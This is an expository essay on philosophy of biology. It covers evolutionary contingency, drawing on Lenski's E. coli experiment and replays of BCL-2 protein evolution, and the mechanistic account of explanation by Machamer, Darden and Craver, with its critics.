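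Gould's own evidence came from the Burgess Shale, a deposit of fossils from the Cambrian period, about 500 million years ago. Many of the lineages in it died out, and Gould thought which ones survived was largely a matter of luck. The philosopher T. Y. William Wong, in *This View of Contingent Life*, reports two problems with this argument. The Cambrian animals may have been less varied than Gould believed, and he never justified the assumption that survival was random. Wong thinks mass extinctions are the most plausible source of the randomness Gould's argument needs.

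### Convergence and one-off forms

The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris (2010), in *Evolution*, takes the opposite view, that evolution can follow surprisingly few paths and is therefore predictable. His evidence is convergence, in which separate lineages evolve similar features. Flight evolved at least twice, and perhaps four times, among the theropods, the group of dinosaurs that gave rise to birds. Bacteria and archaea, two very different kinds of single-celled organism, each evolved a rotating flagellum for swimming. Some bacteria also contain compartments with protein shells much like those of viruses. In the models he reproduces, such a shell has 740 clusters of six proteins and 12 clusters of five. Euler's theorem fixes the number of five-protein clusters at 12, as it does in viruses, so this resemblance may owe more to geometry than to natural selection.

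There are also many cases where evolution did not converge. Woodpeckers dig grubs out of dead wood with their beaks, while the aye-aye, a lemur, uses its fingers. The platypus lives in streams and ponds, which exist all over the world, yet nothing quite like it has evolved outside Australia. Wong calls such one-off forms evolutionary idiosyncrasies. In *The evolutionary contingency thesis and evolutionary idiosyncrasies* (2019), he argues that they are evidence for contingency, just as convergence is evidence against it, and that one could estimate how contingent evolution is from the proportion of each.

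This is a sensible way to use the evidence from nature, but it doesn't isolate strong contingency. One of Wong's four explanations for a one-off form is that its environment was unique. That would explain why the form never evolved again, but it would not show that the same pressures can produce different results. Convergence is also hard to interpret, because nobody controlled where the lineages started or what conditions they faced, and close relatives may resemble each other because they inherited the same genes and ways of developing.

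### Why both the starts and the replicates matter

Experiments can control these things, but most designs still leave out half of the question. Xie, Pu and colleagues (2021), in *Contingency and chance erase necessity in the experimental evolution of ancestral proteins*, compare four:

- One population from one starting point gives one outcome, with nothing to compare it to.
- Several populations from one starting point can reveal strong contingency. But even if they all acquire the same mutation, populations from another starting point might all acquire a different one.
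- One population from each of several starting points can show that outcomes differ, but not why. If a population from ancestor A acquires mutation 1 and a population from ancestor B acquires mutation 2, the ancestors may have made the difference, or either population might have acquired either mutation.
- Several populations from each of several starting points can separate the two. Differences among populations with the same ancestor are due to strong contingency, and any additional differences between ancestors are due to dependence on history.

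The second design is by far the most common. Of the 51 laboratory studies that Blount and colleagues surveyed, 35 followed identical populations side by side, and only 14 compared populations with different histories. In one of the 14, biologists took bacteria from 12 populations that had spent 2,000 generations adapting to glucose, founded three new populations from each and fed them maltose. Their fitness on maltose varied greatly at first but was similar after 1,000 generations, so selection had largely overcome the differences in their histories, at least for fitness.

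### Evolving the BCL-2 proteins again

Xie and colleagues applied the fourth design to a family of proteins that bind to other proteins, including BID and NOXA, and so help control when animal cells die. The human protein MCL-1 binds both BID and NOXA, while its relative BCL-2 binds only BID. The team compared the sequences of these proteins in living animals to infer the sequences of the ancestral proteins, which they then made and tested. The common ancestor of the MCL-1 and BCL-2 groups bound both BID and NOXA, and the BCL-2 branch later lost the ability to bind NOXA.

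The team then chose six proteins as starting points, two human and four ancestral. Three of them bound both BID and NOXA, and the experiment selected for versions that still bound BID but no longer bound NOXA. The other three bound only BID, and the experiment selected for versions that gained the ability to bind NOXA. A virus that infects bacteria carried the gene for each protein, and it could make infectious offspring only if the protein bound the right partner. In the first group, binding NOXA also made most of the offspring noninfectious. Each starting protein evolved four separate times at a raised mutation rate, each time for four days (about 100 rounds of viral reproduction).

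All 24 populations evolved the binding behaviour that the experiment selected for, but through very different amino-acid changes. In total, 100 new amino-acid states (a particular amino acid at a particular site) became reasonably common, at 75 sites in the proteins. Of these states, 73 appeared in only one population, and four appeared in more than one population from more than one starting protein. Two populations with the same starting protein differed on average in 78% of the states they had acquired, compared with 92% for populations with different starting proteins.

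The first figure is evidence of strong contingency, and the increase to 92% is evidence that outcomes depend on history. To compare the two effects more precisely, Xie and colleagues measured genetic variance, the probability that two randomly chosen copies differ at a site that varies. Variance was 30% higher among replicates from the same starting protein than within a single population, and a further 80% higher among populations from different starting proteins. The effect of history grew with the evolutionary distance between the starting proteins, and for the most distant relatives it was about three times as large as the effect of chance.

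Some of the 100 states may not have affected binding, so the percentages alone may exaggerate how many different solutions there were. For example, one mutation that cuts the protein short appeared in all 12 populations that lost NOXA but had no detectable effect on binding. But the team also transplanted sets of mutations that did change binding. Every set had the expected effect in the protein where it had evolved, whereas 11 of 12 transplants into other starting proteins failed. The exception was between the two most similar proteins.

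This happens because the effect of one mutation can depend on which others are present, a dependence geneticists call epistasis. *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* notes that without epistasis for fitness, later changes would not meaningfully depend on earlier ones. Epistasis also helps explain the differences among replicates. When human MCL-1 lost its ability to bind NOXA, the same mutation was common in all four replicates, but it worked only in combination with other mutations, which differed among replicates.

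The binding behaviour repeated because the experiment selected for it. A virus with the wrong binding left few or no infectious offspring, so a population had to evolve some solution or die out. Selection did not require any particular solution, and the solutions mostly did not repeat. Beatty inferred this kind of functional equivalence from Darwin's orchids, but here the starting points were known and the selection pressures were controlled.

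Even the function does not always repeat. Xie and colleagues also selected for proteins that bind NOXA but not BID, a combination that never arose in the family's history. Human MCL-1 evolved it readily. Two versions of BCL-2 that had already evolved to bind the same partners as MCL-1 died out under the same selection, although they could still evolve in another direction.

### One population in twelve

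The best-known replay experiment began in 1988, when Richard Lenski founded 12 populations of *E. coli* bacteria from a single clone. They have since evolved for over 80,000 generations, according to *Simulating the host niche*. Every day, researchers move a hundredth of each culture into fresh medium. Every 500 generations, they freeze a sample, which they can later revive.

All 12 populations now grow faster and have larger cells than their ancestor. They have often accumulated mutations in the same genes, though rarely the same mutations. Only one has evolved the ability to live on citrate, after about 31,000 generations. The medium contains much more citrate than glucose, but *E. coli* normally cannot take up citrate when oxygen is present. In *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population*, Blount, Barrick and colleagues (2012) traced the ability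 to a duplication that put a transporter gene under the control of a DNA switch that is active in the presence of oxygen.

Either this was a very rare mutation that could have happened in any population at any time, or it depended on earlier mutations. Lenski's group tested this by reviving cells from 16 points in the population's past and letting them evolve again. Only cells from generation 20,000 or later evolved the ability, which suggests that an earlier change in the population had made it more likely. Even these cells rarely evolved it, so the replays cannot show precisely when that change happened.

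Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, inserted the switched-on transporter gene into bacteria from different times in the experiment. It seemed to raise the ancestor's fitness by about 1%. It was harmful in 11 of 23 later strains, reducing fitness by more than 20% in five of them. On their account, early citrate users lost out to rivals with much better mutations for using glucose, and some of the rivals' descendants then became unable to benefit from citrate. The ability to use citrate could spread only after further mutations had made it useful again and competition had slowed. *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation* attributes citrate's usefulness to an earlier adaptation to acetate, a waste product of glucose.

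In *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection*, Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016) concluded that the rarity of citrate use in Lenski's experiment was an artifact of the conditions. They gave *E. coli* citrate as its only food, or added a little glucose or glycerol and moved the cultures weekly instead of daily. They obtained 46 independent citrate-using mutants, some after as few as 12 generations. The four they sequenced had the same class of mutation as Lenski's bacteria, and a strain without the transporter gene never evolved the ability.

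Minnich and Hovde (2025) continued the dispute in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*. They point out that Lenski used strain B, which has a broken gene and so needs a second mutation to recover a useful compound that the transporter expels. They think all 12 populations would probably have evolved the ability quickly if he had used the more common laboratory strain K-12. They estimate the probability of both mutations at about 1 in 10¹⁴, or roughly one occurrence among all the cells that had lived by then, and conclude that no special history was needed.

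The estimate is not very convincing, because it multiplies the two probabilities as if one cell had to acquire both mutations at once. If cells with the first mutation can survive and reproduce, the second has many more chances to occur. Strain B also can't be the whole explanation, since the 2016 experiments produced citrate users from Lenski's own starting strain within 63 days. The weekly transfers seem to matter more, because they leave the bacteria with only citrate for days at a time.

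Both sides' explanations imply strong contingency in Beatty's sense. Whether the ability to use citrate depended on earlier mutations or only on a rare accident, the necessary events occurred in one population and not in 11 others that started out the same and evolved under the same conditions. However, Van Hofwegen and colleagues show that this contingency is limited to certain conditions. When citrate is the main way to survive, *E. coli* repeatedly evolves to use it, with the same transporter.

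### Other species, old variation and complex traits

Patton, Meraz and colleagues (2025), in *Historical contingency limits adaptive diversification in a spatially structured environment*, varied both the starting point and the environment. Half of their 24 *E. coli* populations lacked a gene that the bacteria need to form biofilms, films of cells that grow on a surface. Bacteria without the gene were initially fitter than those with it in both environments. In well-mixed flasks, populations with and without the gene then adapted about equally well. In tubes, where a biofilm gives access to the oxygen near the surface, populations without the gene gained only about 4% in fitness over their ancestor, while the other three combinations of gene and environment gained 29 to 40%. Losing a gene can therefore be an advantage at first and still limit later adaptation in some environments.

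N'Guessan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel but distinct adaptive routes in the budding and fission yeasts*, compared much more distant starting points. They let fission yeast evolve for 10,000 generations in the conditions of an earlier experiment with budding yeast. The two species share about 4,500 of their roughly 6,000 genes. Five of the 15 fission yeast populations were lost to contamination and pipetting errors, and the other ten all became fitter. These populations repeatedly evolved changes in how they process sugar that made them less dependent on oxygen, but the changes involved different genes from those that had repeatedly mutated in budding yeast.

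So evolution was fairly repeatable within each species and much less so between them, as expected if evolution depends on history. But the two species may not have faced quite the same selection pressures, even in identical environments. The cultures were short of oxygen, which is a bigger problem for fission yeast because it is worse at living by fermentation.

Evolution was far more repeatable in the fruit flies studied in *Beyond Fixation* (Arnold, Greenspan and colleagues, 2026). Some flies had reproduced early in life for hundreds of generations, on a 10-day cycle, and others had reproduced late, on a 28-day cycle. The team switched ten populations from each cycle to the other. Within about 50 generations in one direction and 140 in the other, the flies' death rates at each age matched those of flies long adapted to the new cycle. Gene frequencies moved in opposite directions in the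 two groups, but very similarly among populations within each group. At the end, the team found no site in the genome where the switched flies differed significantly from the long-adapted ones.

The probable reason is that the flies hardly needed new mutations. With only about a thousand flies in each population, useful mutations would have been rare, but the old variants were still present, some at frequencies so low that ordinary sequencing had missed them. Random mutation, Beatty's first source of strong contingency, therefore played little part. All the flies also came from the same original stock, so the result is weak evidence of what unrelated populations would do.

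Beatty's other source, functional equivalence, may depend on how complicated the function is. In *Phenotypic complexity determines the predictability of molecular convergence*, Jiang, Pennell and Sallan (2026) simulated lineages that could adapt by changing the activity of 50 regulatory genes. The mathematics is that of simultaneous equations. Suppose that two genes have activity levels x and y, and that selection favours a trait for which

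x + y = 10

Many combinations will do, such as 2 and 8 or 5 and 5, and different lineages can settle on different ones. If selection also favours a second trait for which

x − y = 2

then only x = 6 and y = 4 will do. In the simulations, lineages that started far apart generally ended up closer together as the number of selected traits increased. This might explain why very different animals use some of the same genes to build their eyes. The effect was weaker when the genes' influence on the traits could also evolve, and with many traits the lineages ended up less well adapted. These are simulations with a fixed target, so they show what could happen, not how often it does. But they do give a reason to doubt that all functions are as easy to realize in different ways as Beatty's orchids and Rosenberg's account of wings suggest.

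### What a claim of contingency has to specify

Whether these experiments support Beatty depends partly on how one describes their outcomes. Wong argues that a claim of contingency is incomplete until it specifies the outcome, at a particular level of detail, and the set of evolutionary scenarios across which that outcome might or might not repeat, which he calls the modal range. For example, one can describe a peregrine falcon as able to fly, as having wings, or as having pointed wings with stiff feathers. Flight has evolved many times, but wings of exactly that kind may have evolved only once.

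The citrate case shows why the range of cases considered matters. Conway Morris accepts that the evolution of citrate use in Lenski's laboratory was an accident but calls it "of only parochial relevance", because most other microbes can use citrate and wild *E. coli* sometimes acquires the ability from foreign DNA. His claim and that of Lenski's group can both be true, because he is considering microbes in general and they are considering 12 identical populations in one medium.

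How repeatable evolution appears depends just as much on how finely we describe the outcome. In the studies that Blount and colleagues surveyed, fitness tended to be the most repeatable, followed by the genes that changed, and then the exact mutations. Higher fitness alone shows little more than that selection worked, but some of the repeated outcomes are more informative. Lenski's populations all evolved larger cells, although nobody selected directly for size, and mutations in the same genes spread in many of them. We would not expect this repetition from Beatty's comparison of selection to Rube Goldberg.

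The experiments strongly support Beatty's claims about mutations and about many of the means by which organisms perform a function. They give less support to his claims about the functions themselves, at least when selection is strong and the starting points are similar. But a repeatable outcome is not automatically a law, because a modest number of successes cannot rule out exceptions. If we treat the 24 BCL-2 populations as equal trials, 24 successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 12%, since at that rate all 24 would still succeed about 5% of the time (0.88²⁴ ≈ 0.05). Repeatability also often depends on things that evolved and could be lost. The flies responded alike because they shared a stock of old variants, and a population without those variants might respond differently.

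A generalization could include the starting point, as in Sober's conditional law, in which certain initial conditions lead to a certain result. A frozen sample of bacteria is about as close as anyone has come to holding such conditions fixed. Such a law would at best give probabilities for exact mutations, though it might hold almost without exception for a selected function, perhaps only for one strain in one medium. The BCL-2 transplants suggest how narrow the range can be. Each set of mutations reliably changed the binding of the protein in which it had evolved, so the relation was invariant enough to explain that change, but the same mutations failed in nearly every other member of the family.

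## Explaining by mechanisms: the account of Machamer, Darden and Craver

The BCL-2 transplants suggest that an explanation in biology can be sound even if the generalization behind it has limited scope. Machamer and colleagues offered an account of how this is possible in neurobiology and molecular biology. On their view, explaining a phenomenon means describing the mechanism that produces it.

Scientists already used the word "mechanism" often, and a search of titles and abstracts in *Nature* and its sister journals from 1992 to 1997 gave 597 hits. But Machamer and colleagues thought that no philosopher had adequately analysed what a mechanism is. According to Franklin-Hall's *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints* (2016), the paper in which they attempted such an analysis became one of the most cited in the journal *Philosophy of Science*. They did not claim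 that all scientists look for mechanisms, and they left open how far their account applies outside the two fields they discussed.

### The 2000 definition

They define mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes", where the changes run "from start or set-up to finish or termination conditions". The terms mean roughly the following:

- Entities are the things that take part, such as ions, proteins and cells.
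- Activities are what the entities do, and they produce the changes. Scientists usually name them with verbs, such as "bind", "open" and "diffuse".
- Organization covers where the entities are, how they are shaped and which way they face, as well as the order, speed and duration of the activities.
- Set-up conditions are an idealized starting state. They include the relevant entities and their positions, and also background requirements such as available energy and the right acidity.
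- Termination conditions are an end point that researchers single out, such as a finished product or a return to rest.
- Productive continuity means that each stage brings about the next, with no gaps.
- Regularity means that the mechanism works in the same way under the same conditions, always or at least usually. Philosophers have since disputed whether a mechanism has to be regular.

This definition is unusual in treating activities as no less basic than entities. Machamer and colleagues object to speaking only of entities and their capacities, as many philosophers prefer to do, because we identify a capacity through an activity. For example, we know that aspirin can relieve headaches only because we know that it does relieve them. They add that penicillin cures pneumonia only because of something it does. They also oppose reducing entities to processes, as other philosophers try to do,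 because they know of no activity in neurobiology or molecular biology that is not the activity of some entity.

They also avoid describing a mechanism by its inputs and outputs. Most of what matters at the start, such as the shape of a protein or the position of a membrane, is part of the mechanism rather than an input from outside, and often there is no output at the end.

### How a signal crosses a synapse

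Their main example is the textbook account of how one nerve cell, or neuron, passes a signal to another. An electrical signal travels along the first neuron to its tip, which releases a chemical called a neurotransmitter into the synaptic cleft, the narrow gap between the two neurons. The chemical then starts an electrical signal in the second neuron.

| Stage | Entities | Activities |
|---|---|---|
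| The tip of the first neuron depolarizes (its inside becomes less negative) | Sodium ions, sodium channels, cell membrane | Channels open, ions flow in |
| Calcium enters | Calcium ions, calcium channels | Channels open, ions flow in |
| The neuron releases neurotransmitter | Vesicles (small sacs of neurotransmitter), cell membrane | Vesicles fuse with the membrane and empty |
| The neurotransmitter crosses the gap | Neurotransmitter molecules | Molecules diffuse |
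| The second neuron detects it | Neurotransmitter molecules, receptors | Molecules bind to receptors |
| The second neuron depolarizes | Ions, channels, cell membrane | Channels open, ions flow in |

Every stage depends on how the parts are organized. If the two neurons were much further apart, the neurotransmitter would spread out before enough of it reached the receptors. If the receptors faced the inside of the second cell, the neurotransmitter would have nothing to bind to.

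Each line of the table summarizes a smaller mechanism. Machamer and colleagues work through the sodium channel, a protein that spans the membrane. When a neuron is at rest, the fluid inside it is about 70 millivolts negative relative to the fluid outside, and there is more sodium outside than inside. Part of the channel is a corkscrew-shaped stretch with evenly spaced positive charges, which serves as a gate. Depolarization then proceeds as follows:

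1. A depolarization spreading along the neuron makes the inside less negative, which repels the positive charges on the corkscrew.
2. The corkscrew rotates and opens a pore through the membrane.
3. The protein bends, and hairpin-shaped parts of it move into the pore. Their charges let sodium through in preference to other ions.
4. Sodium ions move into the cell by diffusion and electrical attraction, until the inside is as much as 50 millivolts positive.

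In a diagram of the form A → B → C, the arrows stand for activities. If we don't know what activity an arrow stands for, the explanation has a gap. Suppose we knew everything in the table except the role of calcium. We would know that vesicles empty soon after the tip of the neuron depolarizes, and we could use this to predict when the second neuron will respond. But we would not know how a change of voltage across the membrane makes the vesicles open. We would also have no reason to expect that removing calcium from the surrounding fluid would stop the signal even though the first neuron would still depolarize. In fact, calcium ions bind to a protein on the vesicles, which triggers their fusion with the membrane.

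A supporter of the covering-law model could derive the second neuron's response from the regularity and the first neuron's voltage. But even a correct derivation might leave out what a neurobiologist most wants to know, which is how the first neuron produces that response in the second.

### Activities in place of laws

Machamer and colleagues accept that laws describe some activities. Ohm's law applies to the sodium channel, for example. Physiologists write the current through an open channel as

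I = g(V − E)

where g is the channel's conductance, V is the voltage across the membrane and E is the voltage at which sodium would stop flowing in either direction. If g is 20 picosiemens, V is −50 millivolts and E is +50 millivolts, the current is 2 picoamperes inward, or about 12 million sodium ions a second. But the equation applies only once the channel is open. It does not describe how the corkscrew turns or why the pore admits sodium.

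For other activities, they think there is no law at all. Their example is the binding of proteins to particular regions of DNA, which is how cells switch many genes on and off. This is slightly too strong. At a simple binding site, the fraction of the time that a protein occupies the site is

c / (c + K)

where c is the concentration of the protein and K is the concentration at which it occupies the site half the time. This follows from a general principle of chemistry. However, K has a different value for each combination of protein and site, and the formula gives no clue to what the value is. To find out why a protein binds to one stretch of DNA and ignores another, one has to look at how their shapes and charges fit together. So Machamer and colleagues seem to be right about what does the explaining in this case, even if a law describes part of it.

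They argue more generally that activities already provide what philosophers wanted from laws. The regularities in a mechanism are not accidents, and they support counterfactuals. For example, it may be true that if a single base, or letter, in a gene were changed in a certain way and the cell made proteins as usual, the resulting protein would bind its target more tightly, even if nobody ever makes that change. Machamer and colleagues think this gives mechanisms a kind of necessity, and that positing a law behind the activities would add nothing of philosophical use.

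This necessity is conditional on the mechanism operating as usual, much like the limited necessity that Brandon attributes to contingent regularities. Beatty would ask what "as usual" includes, as he did when people added "other things being equal" to Mendel's law. The question is easier to answer for a mechanism, because its description specifies many of the conditions it requires. For the sodium channel, these include the temperature, the acidity and the absence of drugs that interfere with it. An evolutionary change could remove any of these conditions, but that would not undermine the explanation of a neuron that has them.

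According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), critics complain that the appeal to activities offers no deeper account of what activities are. Machamer and colleagues would probably answer that "cause" is too abstract a word to define usefully and that scientists discover particular kinds of causing, such as pushing, dissolving and attracting. They take this idea from Elizabeth Anscombe.

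James Woodward objects that the account does not explain which activities are relevant, and this seems harder to answer. A sodium ion collides with many water molecules on its way into the cell. Colliding is an activity, and it changes the motion of the molecules, but hardly any single collision affects whether the neuron fires. The opening of the channel is also an activity, so to distinguish it from the collisions, one needs to ask what would happen if either were different.

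### Protein synthesis, schemata and sketches

Neurobiologists do not usually want to explain one synapse in one animal. They look for a type of mechanism, and Machamer and colleagues call an abstract description of a type a mechanism schema. One can fill it in with known parts and activities. A famous schema from molecular biology is

DNA → RNA → protein

The arrows stand for many chemical steps. For example, suppose that part of a gene has the bases CGA. The cell makes a strand of messenger RNA in which each base pairs with a base in the gene, so this part becomes GCU. The messenger RNA goes to a ribosome, where a smaller molecule, a transfer RNA, binds to GCU at one end and carries the amino acid alanine at the other. The ribosome attaches the alanine to the growing protein and moves on to the next three bases. Once biologists know how to fill in the schema, they can use it to predict the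 order of amino acids in a protein from the order of bases in its gene.

An abstract schema need not apply widely. The schema above holds for most protein synthesis in most species. Some viruses keep their genes in RNA, and for some of them the schema is just

RNA → protein

For retroviruses it is

RNA → DNA → RNA → protein

These leave out as much detail as the first one but apply to far fewer cases. A description can therefore be abstract (omit a lot of detail) without being general (fitting many cases). This matters for the debate about laws, because someone who sees only the arrows might mistake an abstract description for a universal one.

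A mechanism sketch has gaps that nobody can yet fill. In 1953 the biochemist Paul Zamecnik drew a diagram of protein synthesis that showed where the energy came from and which part of the cell did the assembling. It had no step that put the amino acids in order, though Zamecnik later recalled that his group knew DNA must have some role. A year later the molecular biologist James Watson drew a diagram that included such a step. The physicist George Gamow had suggested that amino acids fit into holes in the DNA double helix. Watson knew that proteins form in association with RNA, so he put the holes in RNA instead. The surrounding bases would give each hole its shape, each shape would accept one kind of amino acid, and neighbouring amino acids would bond.

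Watson's proposal described entities and activities that could have put amino acids in order, but it was wrong. Most of the RNA in a cell is in the ribosomes, and in 1958 two biologists reported that the base sequences of this RNA were very similar across species, although those of the DNA were very different. Holes in such similar RNA could hardly produce the very different amino acid orders of different proteins. Biologists solved the problem by finding new entities, messenger RNA and transfer RNA, and a different activity. The bases put amino acids in order by forming weak hydrogen bonds with each other, not by the shape of holes. Francis Crick had proposed transfer RNA before anyone understood its role, because he reasoned that bases were particularly suited to hydrogen bonding.

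Machamer and colleagues say that even Gamow's holes made protein synthesis intelligible, because they showed how it might happen. That is true, but it makes intelligibility a poor guide to whether an explanation is correct. Later mechanists distinguish a schema that describes how something could work from one that describes, accurately enough for the purpose, how it does work. Deciding between them requires evidence, such as the comparison of ribosomal RNA.

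### Where the explanation stops

The mechanism of the sodium channel is part of the mechanism of depolarization, which is part of the mechanism by which neurons signal to each other, and so on up to the behaviour of an animal. One could also go further down and explain a hydrogen bond by quantum mechanics, but molecular biologists rarely ask for that explanation. Their explanations "bottom out", as Machamer and colleagues put it, in the activities of large molecules, small molecules and ions.

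These activities are of four main kinds: mechanical, such as turning and fitting together; electrochemical, such as bonding and repelling; energetic, such as diffusion; and, occasionally, electromagnetic, such as the conduction of impulses along a nerve. Natural philosophers in the seventeenth century accepted only mechanical activities, so the list has changed before and may change again. Researchers also stop at different points. Someone who studies an animal's behaviour may stop at neurons, while someone who studies neurons may continue to the channels.

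This makes a good explanation depend partly on the interests of a field, but the choice of where to stop does not affect whether the description is true. Going lower would also not make the higher levels unnecessary. A chemist who described every movement of the sodium channel without mentioning that it helps a neuron send a signal would leave out the reason a neurobiologist cares about the channel. Much of the chemistry in these explanations also occurs in non-living things, but the arrangement of the parts is usually found only in organisms.

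### Rival definitions

In 1996, Stuart Glennan defined a mechanism as a complex system that produces a behaviour by "the interaction of a number of parts according to direct causal laws". He thought a lower-level mechanism explains each of these laws, until one reaches the fundamental laws of physics. If this is right, mechanisms depend on laws and cannot replace them. Machamer and colleagues object that their examples rarely involve such laws. They also think the word "interaction" leaves out how the parts produce a change.

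In 2002 Glennan replaced the laws with "direct, invariant, change-relating generalizations", adopting Woodward's notion of invariance. This removes much of the disagreement, because "When the voltage rises, this channel opens" can describe how a part of this neuron works without holding for every channel in nature. The remaining difference is mostly one of emphasis. Glennan's version identifies what an experimenter would vary and measure, which helps with Woodward's question about relevance, while a list of activities makes it easier to follow how the change comes about.

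Glennan also required in 1996 that one could, in principle, take a part out of a mechanism and study its properties elsewhere. Physiologists do this with ion channels by making frog eggs produce them. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the requirement may be too strong for some biochemical mechanisms, whose parts exist only briefly.

William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen's 2005 definition describes a mechanism as a structure that performs a function because of its parts, their operations and their organization. This suits cases such as the control of body temperature, which keeps a state steady and has no obvious end. Machamer, Darden and Craver's 2000 definition can probably cover such cases, because it allows cycles and counts equilibrium as a possible end point, but it fits them less naturally.

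The word "function" causes more difficulty. Rivers erode their banks, and greenhouse gases trap heat, by mechanisms that serve no purpose. Even within biology, researchers want to know the mechanism by which the driving chromosome in maize spreads, whether or not it benefits the plant. One could say that the mechanism's function is to spread the chromosome, but then "function" means little more than "effect".

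Glennan and others have since settled on a looser definition, which the encyclopedia calls minimal mechanism. A mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts whose organized activities and interactions are responsible for it. This definition doesn't require laws, functions or regularity, and some critics think it also leaves out nearly everything of interest. It still excludes jigsaw puzzles, because their organized parts do nothing, and the periodic table, because it sorts the elements without describing a process. It also excludes correlations, however reliable they are. The vaguest words in the definition are "responsible for", and to apply it, biologists need a way to find out which parts are responsible.

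### Which parts belong to the mechanism

When someone touches the roundworm *C. elegans* on the head, it backs away. Most of what is happening inside the worm at the time has nothing to do with its backing away. In his 2007 book *Explaining the Brain*, Craver proposed a test called mutual manipulability. Something inside the worm belongs to the mechanism for backing away if changing it changes the behaviour and changing the behaviour changes it.

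Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (2021), illustrate the test with ALML, a neuron that senses touch:

- In an interference experiment, one removes or silences ALML, taps the worm's head and sees whether it still backs away.
- In an activation experiment, one taps the head of a normal worm and records from ALML while the worm backs away.

If the worm without ALML stays put, and ALML fires when a normal worm retreats, the neuron passes the test. Researchers can also stimulate ALML directly and see whether the worm retreats without a tap.

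Neither experiment is enough by itself. Destroying the cells that digest the worm's food would eventually stop it from backing away too, but a tap on the head presumably makes little difference to digestion. Conversely, many brain scans measure the increase in blood flow to parts of the brain when people perform a mental task. Craver argued that this increase is not part of the mechanism for the task, because people can still perform the task if something prevents the increase.

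The main objection is that the test treats a whole and its part as cause and effect. Craver uses Woodward's notion of an intervention, so a change to the worm's retreat would have to affect ALML only through the retreat. But the firing of ALML is part of the retreat, so nobody can change the whole retreat first and change the firing as a result. The philosopher David Lewis similarly pointed out that saying a whole sentence does not cause one to say its first half. If the test requires an impossible intervention, we cannot use it to identify what belongs to a mechanism.

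Craver and colleagues answer that the experiments are sound but that the old description of them was misleading. Someone who taps the worm's head intervenes on the start of the retreat, not on the retreat as a whole. The experiments then test ordinary causal relations along a chain:

tap → ALML fires → … → worm moves backward

The activation experiment tests whether the tap makes ALML fire when the worm retreats. The interference experiment tests whether the tap can still produce the movement if ALML does not fire, and the stimulation experiment tests whether firing alone can produce it. If all three succeed, ALML lies causally between the tap and the movement, which is what being part of the mechanism means on the revised account.

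They add that the activity has to match across the experiments. Suppose that ALML fires in bursts after a tap, but the experimenter makes the worm retreat by stimulating ALML at a steady 80 impulses a second. The two experiments would then concern different activities, so combining them would be a mistake. The strength of the activity also matters. Extreme stimulation can kill a neuron, but it does not follow that brushing the worm's head with a hair is the first step in a mechanism of cell death.

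In *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, Baumgartner and Casini (2025) think that this reply gives up too much. Craver had wanted the relation between a mechanism and its parts to differ from causation, but on the new account it is just a position in a causal chain. They also object that the revised test can show that something is a part but can't show that it isn't. Craver and colleagues concede that some genuine parts fail the test. Removing one kidney may leave the regulation of body fluids unchanged, because the other compensates. ALML has a counterpart, ALMR, so a worm that lacks only ALML might still retreat. The bracket that holds a bicycle's pedal shaft is part of how the bicycle works, but nobody can make the bicycle move by stimulating the bracket.

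The complaint about causation matters more to philosophers than to biologists, who can use the same experiments however they interpret them. The complaint about exclusion matters more in practice, because a good explanation should leave out things like the extra blood flow. But if preventing the increase in blood flow makes no difference, and researchers have looked for a backup and found none, they can reasonably leave blood flow out on that evidence, even though the test does not prove that they should. Baumgartner and Casini propose their own theory, in which a phenomenon is so tightly coupled to its parts that no experiment can change it without changing at least some of them.

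### How a system works and how it came to exist

None of these experiments would show why worms have touch neurons. In 1984 the philosopher Wesley Salmon distinguished two kinds of causal explanation: constitutive explanations, which describe the parts and activities that make up a phenomenon, and etiological explanations, which describe the causes that led to it. The worm's neurons and muscles explain how it backs away, while its evolution and its growth from an egg explain how it came to have them.

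Both kinds of explanation apply to the citrate-eating bacteria in Lenski's experiment. The transporter protein in their membrane explains how they live on citrate, and the duplication that switched on its gene explains how they gained the ability. Both explanations describe molecular causes, but one could know exactly how the protein moves citrate without knowing whether the duplication was likely. So biologists who agree about the transporter can still disagree about whether the ability depended on a special history.

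The distinction also affects what "function" means. Rosenberg defines functions by natural selection, so identifying them requires some knowledge of evolutionary history. For Machamer and colleagues, a part's function is what it contributes to a mechanism that matters in some context. In their sense, a biologist can study how circulation works and discover that the heart's function is to pump blood, without settling how hearts evolved.

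Beatty therefore largely addresses a different question from Machamer and colleagues. He asks why a generalization holds across so many organisms, and answers that evolution produced it but could have done otherwise. Machamer and colleagues ask how a process works in the organisms that have it. If evolution had never produced sodium channels, their description would have nothing to explain, but that possibility does not make it less accurate about the neurons that exist. Both questions matter when a biologist wants to apply a schema to a species that nobody has studied, because the schema does not specify which lineages have the mechanism.

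## Whether mechanisms need laws, and what they cannot explain

The textbook account of a synapse contains many generalizations, such as that sodium channels open when the membrane depolarizes and that vesicles empty when calcium enters. Leuridan (2010) argued in *Can Mechanisms Really Replace Laws of Nature?* that such generalizations are laws in Mitchell's pragmatic sense, because people can use them to predict, explain or control what happens. If he is right, mechanistic explanations do without strict laws but still use pragmatic ones.

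### Leuridan's argument and the reply

Leuridan makes four claims:

1. No mechanism exists without regularities. The whole must behave in a stable way, and so must enough of its parts.
2. Regularities could exist without any mechanism behind them, perhaps at the most basic level of physics.
3. A model of a mechanism has to include pragmatic laws, because it has to describe the regularities in claim 1.
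4. Researchers can establish a pragmatic law without knowing of any mechanism behind it.

He supports the first claim by imagining a system whose parts all behave at random, unaffected by each other or by their own past. Such a system would be very unlikely to behave regularly as a whole. He supports the fourth by appealing to randomized experiments. If researchers randomly assign patients to a drug or a placebo, the two groups will probably be alike in other respects, including ones nobody has thought of. A difference in recovery is then evidence that the drug works, even if nobody knows how.

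A pragmatic law can also be weak. In the London cholera epidemic of 1854, John Snow recorded 71 deaths per 10,000 houses supplied with sewage-polluted water and 5 per 10,000 supplied with clean water. Even with polluted water, a death in any one house was unlikely, but the fourteenfold difference was reason enough to change the supply.

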